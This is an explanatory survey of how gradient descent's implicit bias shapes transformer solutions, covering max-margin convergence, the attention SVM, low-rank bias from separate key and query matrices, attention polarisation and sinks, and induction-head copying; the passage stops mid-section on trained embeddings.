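# Implicit bias of gradient descent in transformers: which solutions training reaches for different tasks

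## What implicit bias is, and how it is measured in a transformer

In machine learning, implicit bias is a training procedure's tendency to reach some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well, even though no term in the loss explicitly favors them. The loss is the measure of error that training reduces. Implicit bias matters for transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, because a transformer usually has many more adjustable weights than it needs to fit its training data. Many settings of those weights reach the same training loss but can behave differently on new inputs.

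Suppose a training set contains one example, whose input is a string of forty a's and whose correct output is a string of forty b's. A rule that outputs one b for each a fits this example, and so does a rule that always outputs forty b's. Given thirty-five a's, the first rule produces thirty-five b's and the second produces forty. The training example alone doesn't determine which rule the model will learn.

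Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What they do when in doubt*, ran this test on several kinds of network. The training strings had 10, 20, 30 or 40 symbols, and the test strings were up to ten symbols shorter or longer. They trained each network 100 times from different random seeds. A small transformer, with one layer to read the input and one to write the output, followed the memorising rule on every test string in more than 97% of runs and never followed the counting rule. An LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one symbol at a time (here without the attention mechanism described below), counted in all 100 runs when the training string had 40 symbols and in none when it had 10.

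The single example gives no reason to choose one rule over the other, so the choice must come from the learner. These models are old and very small, so their results are a poor guide to current language models, but researchers still use this form of test.

### Four influences on the outcome

The learner in that experiment bundles several things together, and they need separating before anyone can credit the optimiser with the result.

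The architecture, the fixed plan of operations that the weights fill in, limits what a network can represent. A linear model, for example, cannot fit a curve however it is trained. If no setting of the small transformer's weights counts correctly at every tested length, then it fails to count because of its architecture, and the 97% figure alone cannot rule this out.

Within that limit, random weights compute some functions far more often than others. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) generated 1,000 sequences from untrained copies of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. For each sequence, they drew new random weights, supplied one token (a unit of text) and let the model produce 100 more. The sequences were fairly repetitive and compressed well. Replacing GPT-2's default activation function with ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, made the sequences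 simpler, while replacing it with tanh or sine functions made them more complex.

Simplicity bias is a tendency towards solutions that are simple by some stated measure. The measure here is compressibility. Work on Boolean functions, covered in a later section, uses sensitivity, the number of input bits that change the output when flipped individually.

A network's bias towards simple functions before training can persist after training. In another experiment, Teney and colleagues trained two-layer networks on images of a digit next to a coloured band, where both the digit and the colour predicted the label. Networks that computed simple functions when their weights were random relied on the colour after training. Multiplying the input to certain activation functions by a constant makes networks with random weights compute more complex functions, and networks trained with this change relied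 more on the digit. Beyond a certain point, accuracy on the digit fell again.

The optimiser then takes one path from the random starting weights to a solution. To isolate the effect of that path, Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, compared networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with networks whose weights they drew repeatedly at random until they fit the training set. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, the randomly drawn networks averaged 82.8% accuracy on new images. SGD reached 83.6% from the large initial weights used in an earlier study by Chiang and colleagues, and 96.3% from a standard initialisation. Chiang and colleagues had concluded that the optimiser contributes little and that good solutions fill most of the space of fitting weights, an idea called the volume hypothesis. Peleg and Hein's evidence suggests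 that the earlier study found similar accuracy for the two methods because its poorly scaled initial weights made SGD nearly stop early in training.

Later results are more mixed. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that the volume hypothesis fails for networks that are wide relative to their depth and holds for networks that are deep relative to their width. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, across three architectures and two datasets, the advantage of SGD over random sampling generally shrinks as the training set grows. A gap of 13 points on 16 images may therefore overstate what the optimiser contributes when data are plentiful. The compute needed for random sampling grows exponentially with the size of the training set, which limited Peleg and Hein to tiny problems and makes the same test infeasible on a large language model.

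The remaining influence is explicit regularisation. Weight decay, the most common form, shrinks all weights slightly at each step, so a preference for small weights under weight decay is one the designer chose. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, is another form, and Kharitonov and Chaabouni used it at a rate of one half. Vardi (2022) notes in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that networks often generalise well without explicit regularisers, which is the reason to look beyond them.

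The architecture and the optimiser's path are harder to separate than this list suggests. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) counts the parameterisation, the way the weights encode the function, among the sources of implicit bias, because it changes the geometry in which gradient descent moves. In an example from Vardi, writing a linear function as a product of several weight matrices leaves the set of possible functions unchanged but can change which solution gradient descent favours. If the matrices are full, gradient descent tends towards the same solution as for a plain linear model, but if they are diagonal, it tends towards sparse solutions, with most coefficients near zero.

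### Attention in a transformer

A transformer represents each token of its input as a vector of d numbers. With the T token vectors stacked as the rows of a matrix X, one attention head computes, in the notation of Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Support Vector Machines*,

softmax(XQKᵀXᵀ)XV

where Q, K and V are matrices of trainable weights. Multiplying by Q gives every token a query vector, and multiplying by K gives it a key vector. The product XQKᵀXᵀ is a T-by-T table of scores, in which the entry in row i and column j is the dot product of token i's query with token j's key. Softmax works on one row at a time: it exponentiates each score and divides by the row's total, so that the row becomes a set of positive weights that sum to one. Multiplying by V gives each token a value vector, the content it passes on. The output for token i is then an average of all the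 value vectors, weighted by row i.

Suppose a row holds two scores, 2 and 0. Softmax turns them into attention weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If training multiplies Q by five, the scores become 10 and 0, and the attention weights become 0.99995 and 0.00005. The direction of the parameters determines which token scores higher, and their size determines that token's share of the average. In the limit of large parameters, the head picks out one token, which is called token selection.

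A layer usually runs several heads in parallel and passes the result through a feed-forward network. Residual connections add the input of each stage to its output, and layer normalisation keeps the numbers at a steady scale. A full model stacks many layers; the smallest version of GPT-2 has twelve.

### Why gradient descent favours a large margin

The best-understood implicit bias concerns logistic regression, a model with no hidden layers. The model scores an input x by its dot product with a weight vector, w·x. The sign of the score gives the predicted label. If we flip the sign of every input with a negative label, we can treat all labels as positive, so the model gets an example right when its score is above zero. The loss on one example is then log(1 + e^(−w·x)). Gradient descent lowers the total loss by repeatedly subtracting from w a small multiple of the gradient, the vector of slopes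 of the loss. Suppose the data are separable, meaning that some w gets every example right.

Typically infinitely many directions of w then get every example right. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent converges to one of them. The argument starts from the loss, which is above zero for every finite w. Doubling a correct w raises every score and lowers the loss. The gradient is never zero at a finite w, but gradient descent with a small enough step drives it towards zero, so the weights must grow without limit.

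As the weights grow, the examples with the smallest scores come to determine their direction. An example with a large score adds its own vector x to each update, multiplied by roughly e^(−w·x). If one example has a score of 10 and another a score of 20, the first has about 22,000 times the multiplier of the second. The updates soon consist almost entirely of the examples with the smallest scores, known as support vectors. Since the weights keep growing, the starting point stops affecting their direction, which becomes a positive combination of the support vectors. Rescaled, a w in this direction is the shortest one that gives every example a score of at least 1, even though the loss doesn't include this objective. This is called the max-margin direction because it maximizes the margin, which is the smallest score over the training set for weights of fixed length.

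For example, suppose the training points are (1, 0) and (0, 2), both labeled positive. Any w with two positive coordinates classifies them correctly. Scaled to length one, the direction (1, 1) gives scores of 0.71 and 1.41, so its margin is 0.71. The direction (2, 1) gives 0.89 on both, which is the largest possible margin, so the second weight should end up at half the first. We can calculate the weights' path exactly if we replace the logistic loss with e^(−w·x), which behaves the same for large scores, and use gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps. Starting from zero, the first weight at time t is then log(1 + t) and the second is ½·log(1 + 4t).

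| Time t | First weight | Second weight | Ratio of second to first | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 1.161 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 4.62 | 3.00 | 0.649 | 0.012 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 5.30 | 0.575 | 0.000125 |
| 100,000,000 | 18.42 | 9.90 | 0.538 | 0.0000000125 |

At first the longer point, (0, 2), contributes more to the gradient, so the second weight grows larger than the first. Once that point's score exceeds the other's, its contribution shrinks, and the other point turns the weights towards the limit of 0.5. Squaring the training time, from 100 to 10,000, only halves the remaining distance to this limit, while the loss falls a hundredfold.

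Soudry and colleagues show that this pattern is general. The norm (length) of the weights grows like log t, the loss falls like 1/t, and for almost every dataset the error in direction shrinks like 1/log t. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar, 2018) proves a faster rate for step sizes that grow as the gradient shrinks, and *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) extends the max-margin result to large constant steps.

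Because convergence is slow, a classifier can keep improving late in training. Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier for 4,000 passes through its data. Between pass 50 and pass 4,000, the norm of its last layer grew from 13.6 to 27.5 and the error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, although the held-out loss more than doubled. Growing weights increase the probability the classifier assigns to its remaining wrong answers, so the loss can rise while the error falls. Real training also stops at a finite time, so the initial weights can still affect the solution. For the diagonal networks mentioned above, Vardi reports that training from large initial weights to a fixed small loss gives a solution with a small Euclidean norm, whereas training in the infinite limit would favour a sparse one.

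The implicit bias also depends on the loss. Under squared error, a linear model with more weights than examples can reach zero loss at finite weights, and gradient descent ends at the fitting solution nearest to its starting point. This happens because every update is a linear combination of the training inputs, so the weights move only within the span of those inputs. If gradient descent starts from zero, it finds the fitting solution with the smallest norm.

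How much of this applies to transformers depends on the model. *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification* (2025) applies the theorem directly to a linear transformer, which has no softmax and whose output is linear in the trained weights. Tarzanagh and colleagues prove a version for softmax attention, which the next section covers. For deeper networks, the known results mostly require that multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. Even then, they guarantee only a solution that meets the necessary conditions for a maximal margin, and its margin may be smaller than the maximum. Residual connections generally violate the scaling requirement, so these theorems do not cover a standard transformer.

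### The optimisers

Plain gradient descent computes the gradient over the whole training set at every step. SGD uses a small random batch instead, so each step takes less computation but the gradient is noisier. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's past gradients and divides it by the recent typical size of that weight's gradient, so that weights with small gradients still move. Muon also averages past gradients but treats each weight matrix as a whole. It makes the singular values of the update roughly equal, where singular values are the amounts by which a matrix stretches space along perpendicular directions.

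Developers train nearly all large language models with variants of Adam or Muon, often with explicit weight decay, so theorems about plain gradient descent do not automatically apply. In *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) prove that each of these optimisers favours a large margin under its own measure of weight size. A later section discusses this difference.

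### Telling which solution a network has reached

A low training loss does not show which candidate rule a network has learned. The most direct test is to give it inputs on which the rules disagree, as in the counting task, but this is inconclusive when the network follows no rule perfectly. When the training string had ten symbols, for example, the LSTM without attention matched neither rule in any run. Kharitonov and Chaabouni therefore also measured description length. They revealed the answers that one rule would give, a few at a time, retrained the network after each batch, and added up how badly it had predicted the next ones. The total was 49 units for the memorising rule and 88 for the counting rule, so the LSTM leaned towards memorising even though it never followed that rule perfectly.

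Matching outputs don't show how the network computes them. To investigate this, researchers use ablation, in which they set the output of a component such as an attention head to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and repeat the test. If the network loses one ability and keeps the others, the head probably contributes to that ability. But removing a head can also impair an ability it doesn't contribute to by disrupting later layers, and removing a head that does contribute may not change the test result because another head does the same computation.

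Implicit bias can also be measured from the weights. The singular values of a weight matrix give its rank (how many are not zero), its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of their squares), its nuclear norm (their sum) and its spectral norm (the largest). In the one-layer attention model of Tarzanagh and colleagues, training Q and K separately favours a product with a small nuclear norm, which tends to have low rank, whereas training the product as a single matrix favours a small Frobenius norm. The rank is therefore a clue to which solution training reached. Comparing norms across architectures is riskier. Peleg and Hein argue that normalising by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms, as Chiang and colleagues do, is misleading when networks differ in width.

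Researchers can also check whether the direction of the weights has settled. Gronich and Vardi found that the weights of small image classifiers had a cosine similarity above 0.99 (1 means the same direction) with the final weights throughout the second half of training.

When theory supplies an ideal predictor, researchers can compare the trained model with it directly. For a transformer that receives pairs of numbers in its prompt, the ideal may be the least-squares line through those pairs, and researchers compare the two sets of predictions prompt by prompt. Close agreement is weak evidence if another predictor would have given the same answers on those prompts. In a linear model, researchers can compare the weights themselves. Soudry and colleagues built a small dataset whose max-margin direction they knew in advance and tracked the angle between that direction and the trained weights.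 Under gradient descent, the weights approached the max-margin direction. On a stretched version of the same data, Adam also classified every training point correctly, but after two million passes its weights still pointed in a different direction.

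## Picking out one token from a sequence

Picking out one token from a sequence is the simplest task for which researchers have worked out what attention learns. Suppose a model has to decide whether a film review is positive, and the best evidence is the word "superb". A head that attends only to that word gives the strongest prediction. Many different attention weights pick out the right word in every training review, but they can pick different words in a new one.

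Tarzanagh and colleagues study token selection in a model with one attention head. Each training example has T tokens x₁ to x_T, a query vector z and a label Y, which is 1 or −1. The query may be one of the tokens, as in self-attention, or a separate vector. The attention head gives token t the score x_tᵀWz, where W = KQᵀ, and softmax turns the scores into weights. A fixed vector v, the prediction head, then maps the weighted average of the tokens to a number whose sign is the predicted label. Only the attention parameters are trained. If v were trained too, it might fit the labels by itself, and a low loss would not be evidence of what the attention had learned.

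The token score of token t is Y·vᵀx_t, the prediction the model would make from that token alone, with its sign flipped when the label is negative. A higher token score therefore means better evidence for the right answer. The optimal token is the one with the highest token score. In this setting v and the tokens are fixed, so the token scores are too. Training can change only the attention scores, which determine each token's weight in the average.

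Tarzanagh and colleagues describe the solution with a support vector machine (SVM), the standard method for finding a max-margin separator. Their attention SVM is the following problem:

minimise the Frobenius norm of W, subject to (x_opt − x_t)ᵀWz ≥ 1 for every non-optimal token t in every training sequence

The left side of the constraint is the gap between the optimal token's attention score and that of token t. The solution is therefore the smallest W for which the optimal token's score is at least 1 higher than every other token's. This SVM separates tokens within each sequence, rather than examples with different labels as an ordinary SVM does.

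### Why the weights grow and which way they point

Softmax weights sum to one, so the model's prediction, multiplied by the label, is a weighted average of the token scores. For a sequence of two tokens with scores 2 and 0.5, equal attention gives an average of 1.25 and a logistic loss of 0.252. If the better token gets 99% of the attention, the average is 1.985 and the loss is 0.129. The loss would reach its lower limit of 0.127 only if the better token got all the attention.

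No finite W reaches that value, because softmax gives every token a positive weight. To approach it, training must widen the gap between the attention scores indefinitely. The tokens and queries are fixed, so this requires W to grow without limit.

The direction of W depends on how fast the attention weights of the non-optimal tokens shrink. Once the optimal token has nearly all the attention, another token's weight is roughly e^(−gap), where the gap is the optimal token's attention logit minus that token's. In each update, that token contributes the matrix (x_opt − x_t)zᵀ, multiplied by its remaining weight and by the difference in token scores. The tokens with the smallest gaps soon dominate the updates, as support vectors do in logistic regression, and turn W towards the max-margin direction, which here is the direction of the SVM solution.

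The exponential here comes from softmax, not from the loss as in logistic regression. The predictions always stay between the lowest and highest token scores, so the slope of the loss changes only by a bounded factor. An earlier paper, *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2023), therefore covers decreasing losses in general, including one that is the negative of the prediction.

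The constraints can hold only if some W picks out the optimal token in every sequence. Tarzanagh and colleagues prove that such a W exists for almost all datasets when the token dimension d is at least T − 1 and at least n, the number of training sequences. With n ≤ d, the queries are typically linearly independent, so W can send each query to whatever vector is needed. With T − 1 ≤ d, some vector typically gives the required gap over all T − 1 other tokens at once. For 20 sequences of 5 tokens, 20 dimensions are enough. But the same condition also allows a W that picks out any other choice of tokens, including the worst one in every sequence, so it doesn't determine which tokens training selects.

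### Training one matrix or two

Theorists often merge K and Q into the single matrix W, while in a real transformer K and Q are trained separately. The two versions can represent the same functions if K and Q have enough columns, but gradient descent tends to reach different solutions in each.

To compare them, Tarzanagh and colleagues use the regularisation path. They find the weights with the lowest loss within each size limit R, then let R go to infinity. The path is a proxy for gradient descent, whose weights also grow as training continues. They measure size by the squared entries of whichever matrices are trained. If W is trained directly, this is its Frobenius norm, and the path converges to the direction of the attention SVM above.

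If K and Q train separately, the path limits the sum of their squared entries. Suppose W has a single nonzero singular value s. Among the K and Q that produce W, the sum is smallest when each has a single nonzero singular value of √s, and half the sum is then s. If W has several nonzero singular values, the smallest possible value of half the sum is the total of those singular values, which is the nuclear norm of W. The path therefore tends towards solutions of the same SVM with the nuclear norm in place of the Frobenius norm.

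The nuclear norm favours low rank because each further direction adds its full singular value to the norm. For example, a matrix with two nonzero singular values of 1 and a matrix with one of 1.414 both have a Frobenius norm of 1.414, but their nuclear norms are 2 and 1.414.

To see the difference, take two sequences of two tokens each, with queries (1, 0) and (0, 1). The optimal token minus the other token is (1, 0) in the first sequence and (0.6, 0.8) in the second. Multiplying W by the first query gives its first column, and by the second query its second column. So the first column must have a dot product of at least 1 with (1, 0), and the second column must have a dot product of at least 1 with (0.6, 0.8).

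| | Smallest Frobenius norm | Smallest nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| First column of W | (1, 0) | (1, 0.5) |
| Second column of W | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0.5) |
| Rank | 2 | 1 |
| Frobenius norm | 1.414 | 1.581 |
| Nuclear norm | 1.897 | 1.581 |
| Gap when scaled to Frobenius norm 20 | 14.1 | 12.6 |
| Gap when scaled to nuclear norm 20 | 10.5 | 12.6 |

The Frobenius solution is [[1, 0.6], [0, 0.8]] and the nuclear solution is [[1, 1], [0.5, 0.5]]. Minimizing the Frobenius norm is a separate problem for each column, so each column is the shortest that works for its query. In the nuclear solution, both queries share one column, which is longer than the shortest that would work for either but keeps the rank at 1. The last two rows of the table show why the choice of parameters matters. The rank-2 solution has the larger gap, and hence the lower loss, for a given Frobenius norm, but the rank-1 solution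 has the larger gap for a given nuclear norm.

Both matrices select the right token in both training sequences, but they can select different tokens in a new sequence, and the training data doesn't determine which choice is right. Suppose the query is (1, 0) again and the first token minus the second is (−0.4, 1). The Frobenius solution gives a gap of −0.4 and selects the second token, while the nuclear solution gives a gap of −0.4 + 0.5 = 0.1 and selects the first.

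In either case, the rank of an optimal W can't exceed the number of training sequences, because its rows lie in the span of the queries. Tarzanagh and colleagues take this as a reason why, at least when data are limited, K and Q can have fewer columns than the tokens have dimensions, as they usually do in practice.

### From the path to gradient descent

The regularisation path consists of the weights with the lowest loss at each size. Gradient descent only moves downhill from where it starts, so it may not reach them, and Tarzanagh and colleagues prove less about it.

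| What trains | Regularisation path | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| W directly | Proof that the direction converges to the Frobenius solution for the optimal tokens | Proofs of convergence under conditions on the start and the data |
| K and Q separately | Proof that the direction converges to the set of nuclear-norm solutions | Experiments only |

With a small enough step size, the norm of W provably grows without limit from any starting point if either all non-optimal tokens in a sequence have the same token score or every non-optimal token has a gap of exactly 1 in the SVM solution. This result does not establish the direction of W.

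The proof that gradient descent converges to the SVM direction for the optimal tokens assumes that W starts at zero and that the first gradient already ranks the optimal token above the others in every sequence. The first step must be very large, and every later step must keep the optimal tokens ahead by a fixed margin relative to the norm of W. The result depends heavily on the requirement on later steps, which excludes runs that drift towards a different token.

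Such runs occur because gradient descent can settle on a token that is only locally optimal. We can test whether a choice of tokens is locally optimal by solving the SVM with those tokens in place of the optimal ones. The choice is locally optimal if each chosen token has a higher token score than its nearest competitors, the tokens whose gap is exactly 1. A token with a larger gap may still have a higher score than the chosen one.

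Suppose the chosen token has a token score of 1, its nearest competitor scores 0, and the best token scores 2. If the competitor trails the chosen token by 5 in attention score and the best token trails it by 10, their attention weights are about 0.0067 and 0.000045. The gradient then increases the chosen token's lead over its competitor about 148 times as strongly as it increases the best token's attention. If W doubles in size, the ratio rises to about 22,000, so the best token loses its influence on training before it can gain attention. Tarzanagh and colleagues prove that gradient descent converges to a locally optimal direction if it starts close enough to that direction with large enough weights.

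This result is hard to reconcile with a remark in their discussion that the implicit bias doesn't depend on initialisation, because when several choices are locally optimal, the starting point can determine which one training reaches.

The earlier paper trains a single query vector, like the special classification token that some language models add to their input. It proves convergence to the optimal token from any starting point, but only for a training set with one sequence in which all the other tokens have equal token scores. The paper argues that the limit to one sequence is necessary.

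Tarzanagh and colleagues trained the attention on 500 random datasets, each with five sequences of five tokens, for each of several values of the dimension d. The share of runs that reached the optimal tokens approached 100% as d grew, both for W and for separate K and Q. They conjecture that with enough dimensions the optimal choice becomes the only locally optimal one. With fewer dimensions or more sequences, the optimal tokens often have a small margin, and gradient descent then tends to settle on other tokens with a larger margin.

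The experiments also support the predicted difference between the two parameterisations. The trained W became increasingly aligned with the Frobenius-norm solution, while the product of separately trained K and Q became increasingly aligned with the nuclear-norm solution. The test problems were small and randomly generated, with as few as two sequences in two dimensions.

### Prediction heads that need several tokens

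With a linear head, selecting one token is optimal because an average of token scores can't exceed the highest score. In a real transformer, a feed-forward network follows the attention, so a mixture of tokens may give a better prediction than any single token.

Tarzanagh and colleagues construct a simple case where splitting attention can beat selecting one token. They subtract from the linear prediction a penalty equal to a constant times the squared length of the attention output. Averaging perpendicular tokens shortens the output and so reduces the penalty. Suppose two perpendicular tokens of length 1 have token scores 1 and 0.8, and the constant is 0.5. Putting all attention on the better token gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while a split of 60% to 40% gives the maximum, 0.92 − 0.26 = 0.66. If the constant is 0.1 or less, putting all attention on the better token is optimal.

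One proposal is that when a head selects several tokens, W has two parts. One part keeps growing and drives the attention on unwanted tokens to zero, while the other stays finite and sets the proportions among the selected tokens. The growing part would solve a modified SVM, in which all selected tokens have equal attention scores, at least 1 higher than that of any unwanted token. In 500 random trials for each dimension, with a small nonlinear head, the average correlation between this prediction and the trained W exceeded 0.99 at the higher dimensions. The single-token SVM predicted W poorly. The experiment left out every run in which some attention weight fell between one in a million and one in a thousand, where it is hard to say whether the head had selected the token, so the fit is less conclusive than it looks. Experiments support the two-part form, but there is no proof that gradient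 descent converges to it.

### Sparse attention without a sparse task

With a fixed linear head, attending to a single token gives a lower loss than any other attention pattern, so implicit bias affects only which W produces that pattern. But trained transformers often have sparse attention even where the task doesn't seem to require it, which raises the question of whether training favours sparsity when a spread-out pattern would fit equally well.

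*Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (Varre, Rofin and Flammarion, 2026) shows that training can concentrate softmax weights on a few entries. The model consists of p value vectors, which are the columns of a matrix V, and a vector **a** of p attention scores. It has no input tokens. Its output is Vσ(**a**), where σ is softmax, and both V and **a** are trained without constraints. The logistic loss falls as the output moves further in a fixed target direction.

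This model has no best token. Training V alone could make the output as large as needed and drive the loss to zero, whether the attention is spread equally over all p value vectors or placed entirely on one. Yet Varre and colleagues prove that gradient flow on V and a together drives the attention to a single value vector.

Write sᵢ for the attention weight on value vector i, and uᵢ for the dot product of that vector with the target, which measures how useful it is. For a target of length 1, gradient flow changes the two quantities at these rates:

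rate of change of uᵢ = γ·sᵢ

rate of change of aᵢ = γ·sᵢ·(uᵢ − ū)

Here ū is the attention-weighted average of the u's, and γ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as the loss falls. The first equation means that a value vector improves faster when it receives more attention. The second means that its attention score rises when it is more useful than average and falls when it is less useful. Biologists use similar equations for natural selection, where a type spreads if its fitness is above the population's average.

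Suppose two value vectors receive equal attention and have usefulness 0.2 and 0. Their average usefulness is 0.1, so the first attention score begins to rise and the second begins to fall. At first, both value vectors improve at the same rate. Once the first receives more attention, it also improves faster. This widens the difference in usefulness, which moves the attention scores further apart.

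The proof first shows that the order never changes. For each pair i and j, with i the more useful at the start, it tracks the product of two differences:

(uᵢ − uⱼ) · (e^(−aⱼ) − e^(−aᵢ))

The first factor is positive when i is more useful than j, and the second is positive when i has the higher attention score. Their product starts at zero because all attention scores start equal. Its rate of change is a sum of two terms that can't be negative, so the product is positive at every later time. Order preservation means that i and j can't later become equally useful or have equal attention scores, since either would make the product zero.

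Repulsion follows because the difference uᵢ − uⱼ changes at the rate γ(sᵢ − sⱼ). After the start, i always has more attention than j, so the difference keeps growing.

Whether attention becomes one-hot, with one weight tending to 1 and the rest to 0, depends on how long the error lasts as well as on growing differences. Varre and colleagues bound the ratio of any other weight to the largest one by 1/(1 + cG), where c is a positive constant set by the initial weights and the number of value vectors, and G is the total of γ accumulated over training. Under logistic loss, the error fades so slowly that G grows indefinitely, like log t, so all the other weights go to zero. The bound shrinks very slowly, however, and a finite training run may end far from the limit.

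Under squared error, the model can fit the target exactly with finite weights. The error then decays exponentially, G stays finite, and the attention becomes more uneven but does not in general become one-hot. Slower learning should therefore make attention sparser. In simulations, regression problems that gradient descent solved more slowly ended with more concentrated attention.

Training selects the value vector that pointed furthest towards the target at initialisation. All the value vectors could serve equally well, so a small random advantage determines the choice. In the attention SVM, by contrast, a token is selected because it carries evidence, or at least more evidence than its nearest competitors.

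The theorem covers a much simpler object than a transformer's attention, which computes its scores from the tokens and uses the same weights for many sequences. The proof also requires the gradient to point along one fixed direction throughout training, which rarely happens with real data. In simulations, though, the attention still grew more concentrated when this condition failed.

Varre and colleagues also trained small transformers on a task that any attention pattern can solve. They divided the vocabulary into four groups, built each sequence from ten tokens of a single group, and used the group as the label. Any one token is enough to identify the group, so a model can be perfectly accurate whether it averages over all ten tokens or reads only one.

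To test whether a model averages the tokens evenly or relies on one, Varre and colleagues took two sequences with different labels and swapped the token that received the most attention in each. The swap should barely change an even average, since nine of the ten tokens still point to the original label. In a softmax model with one layer and one head, it easily reversed the prediction. The effect gradually disappeared in models with more heads and layers, where different heads concentrated on different tokens. A model can therefore have sparse attention in each head without depending on a single token.

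### Attention sinks

In many language models, some heads give most of their attention to one token regardless of the content, often the first token or a punctuation mark. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. A common explanation is that the head has nothing useful to do at that point in the text. Softmax forces its weights to sum to one, so it has to attend to something, and it can use a token whose value vector is harmless or adds a useful constant.

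Varre and colleagues point out that this explains why a head would produce a constant output, but not why it would get that output from a single token. An average over many tokens could supply the same constant. Their theorem offers a reason for the concentration on one token. If every position in the sequence needs the same output, each row of attention weights becomes one-hot, and all the rows settle on the value vector that was most useful at the start of training. The theorem doesn't explain why the sink is so often the first token, because the proof assigns the number 0 to whichever token starts with the most useful value vector.

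They propose a similar origin for massive activations, a few unusually large numbers in a model's internal vectors that tend to accompany attention sinks. In a version of their model that uses the same matrix for the values and the attention scores, the vector on which attention concentrated also grew without limit.

The equation for the attention scores subtracts the average ū because softmax normalises the weights to sum to one. Replacing softmax with a function that doesn't normalise therefore tests whether polarisation depends on normalisation. A sigmoid, for example, maps each attention score separately to a number between 0 and 1, so raising one token's weight doesn't lower another's. In simulations with sigmoid or ReLU, the attention did not polarise in the same way. With no function at all, the model is a linear network, and V still approaches rank one, but the attention doesn't single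 out one value vector. Normalisation alone isn't enough to produce one-hot attention. Dividing each score by the sum of the scores didn't produce it, while dividing each squared score by the sum of the squares could.

To test whether this carries over to transformers, Varre and colleagues trained two-layer models on random tokens followed by a repeated pattern, in which the last token could be predicted from an earlier part of the sequence. They counted a second-layer head as a sink head if, at the unpredictable positions, it gave more than 90% of its attention to the first token. Attention functions with positive, normalised weights consistently produced more sink heads than the same functions without normalisation. They also produced more than linear attention and other functions that allow negative weights.

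When the loss counted only the predictable token, it did not reward a constant prediction at the random positions, and almost no sinks formed under any attention function. Normalised attention seems to produce sinks when a model needs a constant output, but in these models that need came from the training objective.

They then compared two existing language models with 7 billion parameters, one with softmax attention and one with unnormalised sigmoid attention, matched in training compute and settings. On 1,000 text samples, they measured how much of each head's total attention went to its highest-scoring token. The softmax heads concentrated their attention considerably more. This fits the theory at a realistic scale, but comparing two trained models can't show that the dynamics in the proof caused the difference.

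### Copying a token under squared loss

Varre and colleagues find that attention concentrates only partially under squared error. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026) find a setting where squared error leads to attention on a single token, because the task requires it.

Each sequence in the task consists of random vectors drawn from a normal distribution. The final vector, the query, is correlated with one earlier vector at a random position, and the model must output the vector right after that earlier one. Language models face a similar problem when a first name appears again and the surname that followed it earlier is likely to come next. In this task the vectors are new in every sequence, so the model can't use memorised pairs and has to search the context.

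Transformers solve this with two heads. A previous-token head adds to each position information about the token before it. An induction head in a later layer then attends to the position whose preceding token matches the query and copies that position's content. Gonon and colleagues trained models with 2 to 32 layers, and whenever a model solved the task, both heads appeared as the loss dropped sharply. Networks without attention, of matched size and compute, levelled off at a much higher loss, even when trained for 30 times as many steps.

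The two heads also helped on other data. After training a transformer on this task, the researchers froze everything except its input and output layers and retrained those to classify handwritten characters from a few examples. The retrained model reached 90% accuracy with at most a third of the compute that a model trained from scratch needed.

The theory uses a simplified task and model. The query is an exact copy of the matching vector, and the target has no noise. The previous-token head is fixed, the values are fixed at their correct settings, and training changes only W, the merged matrix in the second layer. The max-margin solution is again the W with the smallest Frobenius norm for which the matching position's score is at least 1 higher than every other position's.

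Squared error often lets training stop at finite weights, as in the model of Varre and colleagues, where the value vectors can adjust. In this task the values are fixed and the target is the content of a single position. A mixture of other positions could happen to match that content, but Gonon and colleagues prove that for random data, with high probability, no finite weights fit the target. This probability rises with the dimension of the vectors relative to the number of wrong positions. In that case, the error can approach zero only if W grows without limit.

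The direction of W provably converges to the max-margin solution if the error goes to zero, the squared gradients have a finite sum over training, and the parts of the gradient peculiar to squared error settle down or become negligible late in training. Those parts arise because squaring the error produces products of the contributions from different wrong positions. These products have no counterpart in logistic regression and could turn W in a different direction.

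The norm of W grows like ½·log t times the norm of the max-margin solution. The factor of ½ comes from how fast the gradient shrinks. If the gap is m, the output's error is roughly e^(−m), and the gradient of the squared error is roughly e^(−2m). A gap that grows at that rate reaches about ½·log t, compared with log t when the gradient shrinks like e^(−m).

Experimental support is uneven. In one representative run, W aligned closely with the max-margin direction, and the researchers' checks supported their assumptions. In other configurations, the cosine similarity generally reached only 0.8 to 0.95 before training ended. Gonon and colleagues say it is unclear whether those runs were converging slowly or had settled on a different direction, such as a locally optimal one. They also leave open whether training K and Q separately would lead to the nuclear-norm solution here.

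### Learning which tokens carry evidence

The attention SVM takes the token scores as given. In a language model, the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens) are trained too, so training also determines which tokens count as evidence. Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, analyse this in a one-layer model for classifying text. They fix the prediction vector v and train the embeddings and a single query vector p.

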